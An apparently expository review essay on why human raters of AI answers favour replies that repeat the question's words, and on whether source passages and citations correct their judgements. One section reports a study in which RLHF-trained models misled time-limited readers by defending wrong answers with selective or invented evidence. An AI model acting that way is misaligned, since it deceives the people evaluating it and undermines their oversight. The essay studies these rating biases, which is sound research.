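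Matching people's words may also help them learn from a system. In *The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations* (2023), Srivastava, Theune and Catala compared an agent that matched participants' words, an agent that avoided them and a condition with no dialogue. The agents explained a set of causes and effects, and participants then answered yes-no, fill-in-the-blank and "what" questions. The dataset record lists responses from 179 people recruited online. Those whose agent matched their words remembered more than either other group, and they did better on yes-no questions that required inference.

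So a rater who prefers an answer that repeats the question's words isn't necessarily making a mistake. If two answers are both faithful, it is reasonable to prefer the one that is easier to understand. The repetition is a problem only if it also keeps the rater from noticing an error or leads the rater to excuse one.

Srivastava and colleagues' later travel-planning study, in which GPT-4 turbo reworded an assistant's replies, is closer to current systems, but its design doesn't address that problem either. According to Schaaij, a person corrected the model's replies before the model reworded them to match or avoid the user's language. This helps keep the content the same in both conditions, but it also removes the mistakes, so the study can't show whether users would accept them.

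### Do people trust an aligned system more?

The results on trust are mixed. In Linnemann and Jucks's second experiment, 135 people listened online to a conversation between a person and the same spoken system. They judged the system more likeable and thought it had more integrity when it used the person's words. Much like raters in a preference task, these listeners were judging replies to somebody else's questions. But integrity is only one part of trust. Sharma and colleagues cite a common account that separates it from ability and benevolence, and a listener could think a system honest without thinking it well informed.

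Spillner and Wenig did ask about ability, and found no notable difference between the three versions of the chatbot Konrad in how much users thought it knew about films. Users' general opinions of it didn't differ either. Konrad failed to answer, or answered incorrectly, about 23% of queries on average, so users had mistakes to notice, and repetition didn't make it seem more knowledgeable despite them. But the groups were small, and so was the difference in repetition. On average, 21% of the words in Konrad's replies came from the user's last message in the template version, compared with 26% and 30% in the other two.

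Other features of wording can affect how accurate a system seems. In *Student Evaluations of a (Rude) Spoken Dialogue System*, Linnemann, Jucks and Brummernhenrich (2018) had 58 young adults judge polite and rude answers to questions that new university students typically ask, and the participants rated the rude system as less accurate. This makes it more plausible that repetition could have a similar effect, but it isn't evidence that repetition does.

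*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, is the newest study here and one of the weakest. Twenty people debated topics such as the legal driving age with two agents based on GPT-4o-mini, one that matched each participant's language and one that avoided it. Average trust was 3.08 out of 5 for the matching agent and 2.79 for the other, but the difference wasn't significant. Participants understood the matching agent's arguments better and found it less demanding. These were the only significant results among eleven comparisons, and both barely reached significance, so chance could explain them. McMahon also cites a 2024 study of a negotiation chatbot by Zhao and colleagues, who found that linguistic alignment had no significant effect on satisfaction or perceived trustworthiness.

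At the end of the headline study by Sharma and colleagues, some participants commented that restating the task made responses less trustworthy. Participants also mentioned irrelevant information, metaphors and a claim by the assistant that it had "thought long and deeply". The researchers didn't vary restatement in the experiment, so these comments don't show that it lowered anyone's trust. Restating a whole task before getting to the point is also more tedious than using a few of the question's words in the answer. Still, the comments suggest that repetition can put people off when it looks like padding.

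### Do they act on that trust?

A person may call one system more trustworthy without being any more willing to do what it recommends. *Does Lexical Coordination Affect Epistemic and Practical Trust?* (Pozzi, Bangerter and Mazzarella, 2024) tested this with scripted partners whom participants believed to be human. Participants made up names for unfamiliar objects. One partner reused all the names, while the other replaced three of the six. Afterwards, the partners gave conflicting advice about which of two texts would be easier to type.

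About half of the participants (26 of 51) followed the advice of the partner who had reused all their names. Another 51 chose a partner for a further game, and 27 of them picked the one who had reused the names. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the advice result runs from about 37% to 65%, which just includes the 64% from the 2023 trust experiment.

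In a second experiment, both partners began by reusing all the names, but one later dropped half of the names for the unfamiliar objects. When the partners gave conflicting advice, 27 of 49 people followed the consistent partner, which isn't significantly more than half. Yet the same people said they would rely more on that partner's advice in future (3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for the other partner). In a separate group of 49, 34 chose the consistent partner for another game. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in a partner who abandons a shared term, but not in one who never adopts it.

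If that also holds for question answering, a system might lose trust by switching from "the Forth Bridge" to "the crossing" halfway through a dialogue. A short reply such as "4 March 1890" wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because it doesn't replace the agreed name with a different one. The baseline in the preference task often gave short replies like this.

McMahon also measured persuasion by asking participants how much they agreed with a statement before and after each debate. On average, they moved 5.7 points out of 100 towards the matching agent's position and 7.2 points towards the position of the agent that avoided their language. The difference was far from significant. It is also hard to interpret, because the agent that avoided their language could adopt the manner of an analyst or a policy adviser, which may have made its arguments sound more expert.

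There is reasonable evidence that repeating the question's words can make people trust a correct answer more, though the effect doesn't appear in every setting and may partly reflect a preference for complete sentences. There isn't yet good evidence that repetition makes people choose an unfaithful answer. The 2023 preference task didn't isolate the effect of repetition, and the trust experiment, which tried to, had no unfaithful answers. To test this, researchers would have to offer raters a wrong answer that repeats the question's words and a right one that doesn't, with as little other difference between them as possible.

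## Why might repeated words make an answer seem right?

Suppose the question is "When was the Forth Bridge opened?" and a rater chooses "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" over "4 March 1890", although the passage gives the second date. Repeating the question's words could have helped the wrong answer in several ways. The rater may have taken the repetition as a sign that the system understood the question, or may have found the familiar words easier to read and mistaken that ease for truth. Some raters may use the match between question and answer as a rough test of whether the answer is right. Others may not want to spend time on the passage, so they judge by what they can see in the answer. These explanations could all be true at once, but what would weaken the effect depends on the explanation.

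### Evidence of understanding

In conversation, people often repeat each other's words to show that they heard them. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that a speaker has asked a question only once the speaker and listener have said and heard it and come to believe, together, that the listener has understood it well enough for their purposes. They call this process grounding, a different sense of the word from whether a passage states an answer.

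A listener can give five types of evidence that they have understood a speaker, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, going on to a relevant next turn, acknowledging what the speaker said ("uh huh"), demonstrating understanding, and repeating the speaker's words verbatim.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes an earlier study of British telephone calls to directory enquiries, in which customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Operators often repeated the names, towns and street addresses that customers gave them. The operators' repetition is closer to what GPT-3 does when it repeats a question. From it, the customer can tell that the operator is looking for the right person in the right town, but the operator can still read out the wrong number. The study only recorded what people did, so we can't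 tell from it whether repetition made customers trust the number more.

Repetition isn't perfect evidence of understanding. Clark and Schaefer note that it shows what a listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood. *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) reproduces a conversation between two players of a maze game. The first player described the second's position as "one along" and "one up", and the second agreed. About thirty utterances later, the second player explained that he was "two along, two up", counting the first box as one up. The players had agreed on the words but were counting the boxes differently.

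A reply can also show understanding without repeating anything. In one conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, a man asks how much Norman gets off, and another replies "only Friday and Monday", which makes sense only if he took the question to be about time. Clark and Schaefer point out that "about six hundred pounds a month" would have revealed a misunderstanding. Similarly, "4 March 1890" shows that the system interpreted the question as asking for a date. It doesn't show which bridge the date refers to, so repeating "the Forth Bridge" adds some evidence of understanding.

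People may want more evidence of understanding from a machine than from another person. Chiesurin and colleagues suggest this is one reason their raters trusted fragments and pronouns less, although people use both to show understanding with each other. People may also need more explicit evidence when they can't see their partner. Clark and Schaefer cite a count in which speakers followed up an answer with a remark such as "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where nobody can see a nod. However, the raters in the preference task were reading somebody else's dialogue, so they had less reason to care whether the system had understood the user.

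Pickering and Garrod think that most repetition is automatic rather than a deliberate signal. In their account, hearing a word makes a speaker more likely to use it, and this also helps the two speakers form the same picture of the situation. If they are right, shared words may be a fairly good sign of shared understanding between people, even when nobody intends them as one. But psychologists still disagree about how much speakers adapt automatically and how much they respond to what they know about their partner. *Towards alignment strategies in human-agent interactions based on measures of lexical repetitions* (Dubuisson Duplessis, Langlet and colleagues, 2021) describes this debate and mentions research suggesting that speakers in ordinary conversation may diverge in their wording, and that repetition may be more typical of people working on a task together.

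Repetition can also be a sign of a problem with understanding. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?" because she hasn't understood him. *Phonetic and sequential differences of other-repetitions in repair initiation* (Walker and Benjamin, 2017) distinguishes two ways of repeating a partner's words to deal with such problems, which convey different degrees of understanding.

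Even a reply phrased as a statement may not reassure the user. In a dialogue that Dubuisson Duplessis and colleagues reproduce, a user asks an artificial agent what makes Alice smaller in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The agent, which a person was controlling behind the scenes, replies that "throughout the book there are many making her smaller". The user says they didn't understand.

If raters reward repetition as evidence of understanding, they should reward it less when they know that both systems understood the question. A researcher could test this by telling raters, for example, that both systems took the question to be about when the Forth Bridge opened. Raters should also reward repetition more when a question is easy to misread, such as "How old was he when it came out?" A clear paraphrase should raise ratings about as much as the original words, because nobody doubts that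 the system received a typed question.

### Ease of processing

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take in information. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that affect it, such as the contrast between text and background, the print font and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. None of these affects whether a statement is true, but people may still take the ease as a sign of truth. A rater who has just read "When was the Forth Bridge opened?" should find the words "The Forth Bridge was opened" easy to read in the answer.

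*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether people judge statements true more often when they are easier to read, without repeating any statements. 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that were easy to see, such as blue and red, and others in colours that were harder to see, such as yellow. Students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

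Repeating a whole statement has a larger effect. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled the results of 70 studies and estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists later demonstrations with claims including rumours, fake news and health information.

One large experiment lets us compare the effects of repetition and truth. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) showed 321 people 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each. The participants then judged whether each of these statements and 60 new ones was true. Half the statements in each set were true.

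| Statements | Judged true |
|---|---|
| Repeated | 63.3% |
| New | 50.7% |
| Actually true | 58.9% |
| Actually false | 55.0% |

Repeating a statement raised the share of "true" judgements by 12.6 points, about three times the effect of its actually being true (3.9 points). Participants also responded faster to repeated statements (3.8 seconds on average) than to new ones (4.4 seconds), which fits the idea that repeated statements were easier to process.

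Ease can affect people's confidence in their own answers too. Koriat (2008) cites several studies in which people were more confident in answers that came to mind quickly, whether or not the answers were correct. In one, Kelley and Lindsay (1993) made answers to general-knowledge questions come to mind faster by showing participants those answers beforehand. This is less direct evidence about raters, who read someone else's answers rather than recalling their own.

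Fluency may not favour the wrong answer about the bridge. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants had already seen the entire statement, including the part that could be false. The question about the bridge contains no date, so "in 1882" is new and only the uncontroversial part of the wrong answer is familiar. The right answer is also three words long, so it may take less effort to read. And a rater who has read the passage has seen "4 March 1890" there, which should make the right answer feel more familiar.

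If fluency matters, raters should lean towards the wording of whichever text they read just before the answers, whether that is the passage or the question. Printing the repetitive answer in pale grey should also reduce its advantage. Knowing that the system understood the question should make little difference, since the repetitive answer would be just as easy to read.

### Matching words as a shortcut

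Manuals on writing multiple-choice tests warn against "clang associations", which are options that repeat words from the question. Suppose a test asks which country Panama hats originally come from and offers Ecuador, Panama, Cuba and Mexico. A student who doesn't know may well pick Panama, but the answer is Ecuador. If the matching option were correct, the same student would get a mark without knowing the answer. The manuals' advice is a reason to suspect that matching words influence people, but it doesn't show how often they do.

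A rater could use the same shortcut to choose between two answers, by noticing that one contains the words of the question and concluding that it probably answers the question. This could happen even if that answer didn't feel easy to read.

Comparing an answer with the question is a sensible way to catch some mistakes. It lets a rater see that "The Tay Bridge was opened in 1887" is about the wrong bridge. But it can't show that "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" is wrong, because the right date isn't in the question. Most of DPR+GPT-3's unfaithful answers had this second kind of problem. A rater who only matched words would also undervalue "4 March 1890", a correct answer that repeats none of the question's words.

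In a related effect, the Moses illusion, people can miss a mistake when the rest of the wording fits. Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 298 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a similar mistake. One option was always "This question can't be answered in this form". The students still chose the answer that ignored the mistake on an average of 7.74 of the 20 questions that contained one, or 39%.

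The comparison with preference tasks is loose, because the mistakes were in the questions and the students had to notice them from their own knowledge, whereas raters can check an answer against a passage. Still, the students had an explicit way to object and often didn't use it, so a partial match can evidently be enough for people to continue without objecting.

If raters judge answers by whether their words match the question, repeating distinctive words such as "Forth Bridge" should help an answer more than repeating "the" and "was". The answer should keep its advantage when shown in pale grey text, if raters can still read it, but lose it when the researcher replaces the matching words with synonyms. Warning raters that wrong answers often repeat the question should also reduce this advantage. Higher pay might not, because a rater who believes in the shortcut may apply it more carefully.

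### Saving effort

To check an answer, a rater has to read the passage, find the relevant sentence and compare it with both answers. Reading the answers alone is much quicker. Survey researchers, following Jon Krosnick, use the term satisficing for a similar shortcut, in which respondents give an answer that seems good enough when a better one would take more thought.

Raters who earn a fixed amount per task also have a financial reason to hurry, because time spent checking the passage lowers their hourly pay. Chiesurin and colleagues, for example, paid $0.29 per task. At that rate, a rater who finished each task in one minute would earn $17.40 an hour, and one who spent a second minute checking the passage would earn $8.70. These times are illustrative.

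An answer that repeats the question can also save effort harmlessly. Clark and Brennan argue that people in a conversation try to minimise their combined effort. A rater who likes a self-contained answer because it saves effort may still have checked the date carefully.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people rely less on repetition when mistakes cost them money. One group gained 10 cents for each correct judgement and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score was worth €12. A second group played for half as much, and a third had no bonus. The first group took longer over each judgement than the group with no bonus (4.2 seconds compared with 3.8), so the money apparently made them try harder.

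The bonus didn't make participants more accurate. The highest-paid group judged 52.1% of the statements correctly, compared with 52.5% for the group without a bonus. Repetition raised the share of "true" judgements by 12.1 percentage points in the two paid groups and 13.4 in the unpaid one. This difference was barely significant in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, and it was no longer significant when they left out two people who had answered "false" every time.

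So a lack of effort probably isn't the main reason repeated statements seem true, but it could still matter a lot in preference tasks. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants had nothing to look up, and the researchers had asked them to turn off their phones. Extra effort only gave them longer to search their memories, and their scores suggest that they remembered little that helped. A rater with the passage on the screen, however, can check whether an answer is faithful by reading for a few more seconds.

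The trust experiment by Chiesurin and colleagues is a bigger problem for this explanation, because its raters favoured repeated words even though they had no passage to check and all the answers were correct. Saving effort also can't explain why a rater in a hurry would rely on repeated words rather than length or detail, which are just as easy to see. This explanation has to be combined with one of the others. For instance, a rater might skip the passage to save time and then choose the answer that seems to show a better understanding of the question.

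### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about how much more raters should prefer an answer that repeats the question's words, so changing one feature of the preference task at a time could help to tell them apart.

| Change to the task | Evidence of understanding | Ease of processing | Matching words | Saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell raters that both systems understood the question | Smaller gain | Little change | Little change | Little change |
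| Print the repetitive answer in a faint colour | Little change | Smaller gain | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the question's words with clear synonyms | Little change | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Depends on what raters fall back on |
| Pay raters for accuracy or give them more time | Little change | Little change | Little change | Smaller gain |
| Mark the sentence in the passage that gives the answer | Little change | Little change | Little change | Smaller gain |

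Chiesurin and colleagues didn't vary any of these features, and more than one explanation fits each of their experiments. The trust experiment perhaps best fits the idea that raters take repeated words as evidence that the system understood the question. Raters who believed both answers were correct had no errors to look for, but they could still prefer the system that seemed to have followed the conversation. They could equally have chosen the answer that was easier to read.

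The last row of the table needs careful interpretation. If a researcher marks the sentence with the right date, raters will probably reject "1882" whatever first attracted them to it. Fewer wrong choices would then show that the marking works, but not that raters had been saving effort. It would help to include pairs in which both answers are faithful and only one repeats the question. Raters who had used the repeated words in place of checking should care less about them once they can easily confirm both answers. Those who found the repetitive answer easier to read, or thought it showed more understanding, should still prefer it.

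## Does showing raters the source passage correct their judgements?

A rater who doesn't already know when the Forth Bridge opened needs the source passage to find out that "1882" is wrong. Chiesurin and colleagues showed raters the source passages in their preference task, and raters still often chose unfaithful answers. The passages may still have helped, since raters might have chosen unfaithful answers even more often without them.

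A researcher can withhold the source passage, make it available or require raters to use it. Studies of sources and citations suggest that people judge better when they check a source, but that many don't check even when they can.

### What the 2023 study showed its raters

Chiesurin and colleagues withheld the passage for two of their questions and showed it for the other two.

| Question | Who answered | Passage |
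|---|---|---|
| Is the answer plausible? | Two expert annotators | Withheld |
| Is the answer faithful? | The same two annotators | Shown |
| Which answer is better? | 115 crowdworkers | Shown |
| Which answer is more trustworthy? | 38 crowdworkers | Withheld |

Annotators were never asked the same question both with and without the passage, so the study does not estimate the passage's effect. The closest comparison is between their judgements of plausibility, made before they saw the passage, and of faithfulness, made about the same answers afterwards. They found far more answers plausible than faithful. However, they were also answering a different question by then. An annotator could find "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" plausible without knowing whether the date was right.

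The two crowdworker tasks are even harder to compare, because the trust experiment used edited pairs in which both answers were faithful, while the preference task used the systems' own answers. To measure the passage's effect, the researchers would have needed to give two groups of raters the same pairs and the same question, and show the passage to only one group.

### Did the raters use it?

The only evidence on this comes from the optional comments in which raters explained their choices. Chiesurin and colleagues counted how many of these comments referred explicitly to the document.

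| Comments | Total | Mentioned the document |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred a GPT-3 system to the baseline | 558 | 27 (5%) |
| Preferred the baseline to a GPT-3 system | 359 | 76 (21%) |
| All comments in the preference task | 2,170 | 286 (13%) |

Raters who preferred the baseline were about four times as likely to mention the document. Perhaps those who checked the passage noticed GPT-3's unsupported claims and chose the baseline, while those who didn't check chose GPT-3's answers for their style. This would fit the researchers' view that the form of GPT-3's answers made people feel less need to check the source.

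But the gap could also arise if both groups read the passage equally often. A rater who picks "4 March 1890" over a longer, friendlier answer can give few reasons other than that the passage confirms the date, while a rater who picks the longer answer can mention its detail or tone, even after checking every claim in it. The baseline answers that raters chose were also faithful much more often than the GPT-3 answers they chose, so raters who preferred the baseline could more often cite the passage as support.

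Raters may have left the document out of their comments because they were following the instructions, which were to be specific about the parts of "the question and answers" that had mattered. A comment that doesn't mention the document is therefore weak evidence that the rater ignored it.

Many raters also left no comment. The published totals imply that raters chose the GPT-3 answer alone 1,218 times and the baseline answer alone 732 times. If the researchers counted comments on these choices, about 46% of the GPT-3 choices and 49% of the baseline choices had one. Because the rates are similar, it is unlikely that raters who chose one answer were keener to comment than those who chose the other, but the rates don't show how raters who left no comment used the passage.

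### "A document to back up the claims"

The instructions may have given raters little reason to check the answers against the passage, since they described it as a document "to back up the claims made in the answers". Raters who took this to mean that the passage supported both answers could sensibly choose the more detailed or better written one without looking for errors. Others might have read it as an invitation to check whether the passage did support the claims. Chiesurin and colleagues didn't try any other wording, so we can't tell how many raters read it each way.

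The experts, by contrast, knew from their instructions that the task was meant to compare the answers with the passage. This could explain part of the difference between the two groups' judgements, even if the crowdworkers were just as able to spot an error.

Researchers could give half of the raters a neutral instruction, such as "The document may support both answers, one of them or neither", and give the other half the original wording. If the first group chose fewer unfaithful answers, the original wording would partly explain the 2023 result.

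### Judging with and without the source

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, collected ratings of news summaries with and without the source article. In one task, crowdworkers did not see the article and rated how much they liked each summary. In another, they saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. Both tasks used the same 100 articles and a scale from 1 to 5, with three ratings for each summary.

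Showing raters the article made little difference to how the systems compared. Across 12 summarisation systems, average scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.926. Twelve systems is a small sample, but even the lower end of a rough 95% interval is about 0.75. Having the article also didn't weaken raters' apparent preference for longer summaries. The correlation between score and summary length was 0.833 without the article and 0.875 with it.

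Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks on summaries from GPT-3 and three other models, and on the dataset's reference summaries. In a third task, raters judged how closely a model's summary matched the reference summary in content.

| Summary written by | Without the article | With the article | Compared with the reference summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 |
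| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| Reference summary | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

Giving raters the article changed no score by more than 0.09 and left the order the same, with GPT-3 first and the reference summary last. But when raters had to compare the summaries with the reference, GPT-3 fell to last place among the four models. A second text can evidently change people's judgements a great deal when they have to compare something with it.

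Another analysis covered four individual annotators who had rated around 20 examples. An annotator's scores for summaries when they had the article correlated more strongly with the scores they had given before seeing it (0.404) than with the other annotators' scores with the article (0.188). The sample is tiny, though, and the annotators may have remembered their earlier scores or wanted to be consistent.

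These results suggest that showing raters the passage might also make little difference in preference tasks, but they don't show that it would. Raters can reasonably disagree about which parts of a news article are important, but they have less room to disagree about whether a passage gives 1882 or 1890 as the date of an opening. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask raters to look for unsupported claims, which is where a source would probably help most.

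*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing raters evidence clearly helped them check facts. Raters judged whether statements were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. Some kinds included the assistant's verdict, while another showed only the evidence it had collected, alongside search results. When the assistant's verdict was correct, raters who saw only the evidence and search results were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% at baseline. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence didn't make raters less accurate.

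No other kind of help had both advantages. Some kinds led raters to rely too much on the assistant, so that help was the most useful when the assistant was right and the most harmful when it was wrong. These results cover only cases in which the assistant wasn't very confident, and raters judged single statements rather than pairs of answers. Still, they show that relevant text can help people judge more accurately whether something is true.

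### When there is too little time to read

A source can't help much if raters don't have time to find the relevant part. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of situation with long passages. They had 35 experienced readers judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

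Each reader received a question with two possible answers, a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), and the answer the model chose, with its argument for that answer. Readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. At 250 words a minute, reading the whole passage would have taken about 15 minutes. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be careful.

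The training barely improved the model's accuracy but made its answers harder to judge. The researchers trained one version on judgements of similar question-answering arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.

| Training based on | Readers' error rate before | Readers' error rate after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
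|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Guessing would have given readers an error rate of about 50%, so they did worse than guessing with one of the trained models. The passages contained enough information, because other people had worked out the correct answers from them without a time limit. The readers reported that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, which is hard to detect without reading the passage carefully.

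Wen and colleagues didn't include a group without the passage, so they can't show how much it helped. Their model, based on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, is also very small by current standards. But their time limit is still relevant to the 2023 preference task. Raters in that task had only one Wikipedia passage to read and no reported deadline, but their flat payment rewarded speed.

### How often do people open a source?

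Hiding a source until someone clicks on it gives researchers better evidence of whether people look at it than comments do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues asked people to accept or reject an AI model's verdicts on factual claims, and let them open two passages of evidence for each claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any.

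People check much less than that in other settings. Warren and colleagues cite a question-answering study in which participants clicked on at least one listed source only 22–28% of the time. Participants who saw sources still relied less on wrong answers. Because the sources were all of high quality, Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have helped more than their contents.

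The rate was lower still in an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants randomly received answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were numbers in brackets, and hovering over one showed its web address. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and these checks may have involved only a glance at the address.

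Differences in the task probably explain much of this variation. Warren and colleagues' participants had to decide whether a claim was true and could open the evidence with one click, while Ding and colleagues' participants only had to report how much they trusted an answer to their own question. A preference task that asks which answer is "better" falls between the two. Chiesurin and colleagues displayed the passage without requiring a click, which made it easier to read but left no record of who had read it.

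Checking sources usually seems to help people who do it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed people as they answered questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, they answered correctly after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of these they had checked sources. In the other four, ChatGPT had provided no sources, and people found the error in other ways, such as asking it repeatedly about the same point.

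Participants checked sources in 30 cases and still agreed with a wrong answer in four of them. ChatGPT wasn't wrong in all 30, so four in 30 understates how often checking failed to correct a mistake. In the cases where participants checked sources and either corrected ChatGPT's mistake or repeated it, they corrected it seven times and repeated it four times. These numbers are small, and participants chose when to check, so they may have checked when they already suspected a mistake.

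### Citations can persuade without being read

If people rarely open a source, its presence may affect them more than its contents. Ding and colleagues tested this by replacing half of their participants' citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

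Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. All the citations looked like ordinary numbers until someone moved the mouse over them, so this difference probably came from the people who checked. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, and a single irrelevant address could have made a participant suspicious of every later answer. Checking was also associated with lower trust in general, but it isn't clear whether people lost trust because of what they found or checked because they were already doubtful.

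Miroyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Search Arena votes. Irrelevant citations were linked to preference almost as strongly as supporting ones, and the number of citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to had no significant effect. Users could have opened the cited pages, but apparently too few did, or too few cared enough about what they found, to put such answers at a clear disadvantage.

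Experts may be harder to impress. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had researchers compare answers to scientific questions. Each answer cited published papers, and a language model judged whether the citations supported the text. The table shows how strongly each feature was linked to preference in the two projects. Positive numbers mean answers with more of the feature tended to win.

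| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

In SciArena, researchers preferred answers with supporting citations and tended to reject those with irrelevant or contradicting ones. They also seem to have cared less about length and the number of citations than Search Arena's raters did, perhaps because they read the sources. But they may also have known the papers already, and those who took part in the initial phase had an hour of training. The answers also differed because the SciArena team removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the comparison with Search Arena doesn't show what effect access to sources has.

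A later analysis of the same votes shows how easily such figures can change. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from a similar dataset, ResearchQA. The raters in both could consult the cited sources. The researchers counted the citations in each answer and measured how evenly they were spread over different papers. An answer with four citations would score 2 on this measure if each cited a different paper, and 0 if they all cited the same one.

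Raters preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. On the SciArena data, a one-standard-deviation increase in citation variety was associated with a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5 point lower chance. On ResearchQA, the chance was 11.7 points higher for variety and 6.5 points lower for number.

Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive link between the number of citations and preference, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one, although both used SciArena votes. One likely reason is that answers with more citations also tend to cite a wider range of papers. If readers like the range but find the extra citations distracting, a model that includes only the count will mix the two effects. The Search Arena figures might also change if the analysis accounted for more features of the answers.

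Raters with access to sources may still judge citations by their appearance, since a reader can see how many papers an answer cites without opening any of them. In ResearchQA, raters also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the list of references, a mismatch that is visible in the answer itself. Hou and colleagues found that four language models preferred varied citations too, and on the SciArena data this preference was stronger than in people (5.2 to 7.5 points). The models had seen only the answers and couldn't look up the sources.

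Hou and colleagues think even experts may judge citations lazily. They recommend giving raters clear criteria for citations and tools that show them the important passages from each source.

A citation attached to one answer can make that answer look better supported than its rival. In the 2023 preference task, however, raters saw the gold passage alongside both answers, so its presence alone gave them no reason to prefer either one, though it could have made both seem more reliable.

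### Telling raters which answer has support

Researchers can also check the answers for raters and tell them the result. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to 30 questions. The better answer drew on relevant passages. The weaker one either came from a language model's memory or covered only part of the topic. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and judged it again.

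Before the explanations, workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 cases (28%), and afterwards in 165 (55%). They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 69 cases.

| Explanation | Switches to the better answer (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Links from individual statements to supporting passages | 27 |
| A list of supporting passages | 23 |
| A note on how much of the topic the answer covers | 19 |

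This is the largest improvement in any of these studies of paired answers, but the explanations told workers what was wrong with the weaker answer. If that answer came from the model's memory, for instance, the explanation might say that it had "no traceable origin". The result shows that people respond to a warning about missing support, but not that they would notice the problem themselves by comparing an answer with a passage.

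Asking the same question twice may also have inflated the effect, because people who are given new information and asked again may feel they ought to change their minds. A control group that judged the pairs twice without explanations would have helped to rule this out. The results also depend heavily on a few people. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

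Workers still didn't favour the better answer in 45% of cases, even though the explanations had revealed the other answer's weaknesses. Some may have rated the two equally, since the five-point scale allowed this. Others wrote that the weaker answer was clearer or gave more practical advice, or that sources didn't matter for a question of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. These judgements aren't necessarily mistakes, because the researchers had asked whom to trust, not which answer had a source. Workers took sources more seriously for factual questions, though one praised an answer because its quoted sources "look authoritative", which again suggests that appearance matters.

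### Can a passage make its own wording look right?

Showing the passage could also introduce a new bias, if raters favour answers that repeat its wording. For example, if the passage is "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890", an answer that copies it gives the same date as the answer "The crossing entered service on 4 March 1890". A rater who has just read the passage may still prefer the copy because its words match.

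Showing raters the passage might even strengthen their preference for wrong answers that repeat the question. "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" shares more words with the passage than the correct answer, "4 March 1890", does, because the passage also contains the words that the wrong answer takes from the question. A rater who only glances between the two texts could see the longer match and miss the wrong date.

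Machine translation researchers have argued over a similar problem. People who don't know the original language often judge a translation by comparing it with a human reference translation. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, concluded that the reference strongly biased these judgements. Ma and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They identified possible errors in the earlier analysis, and their own study with crowdworkers found no significant evidence of the bias.

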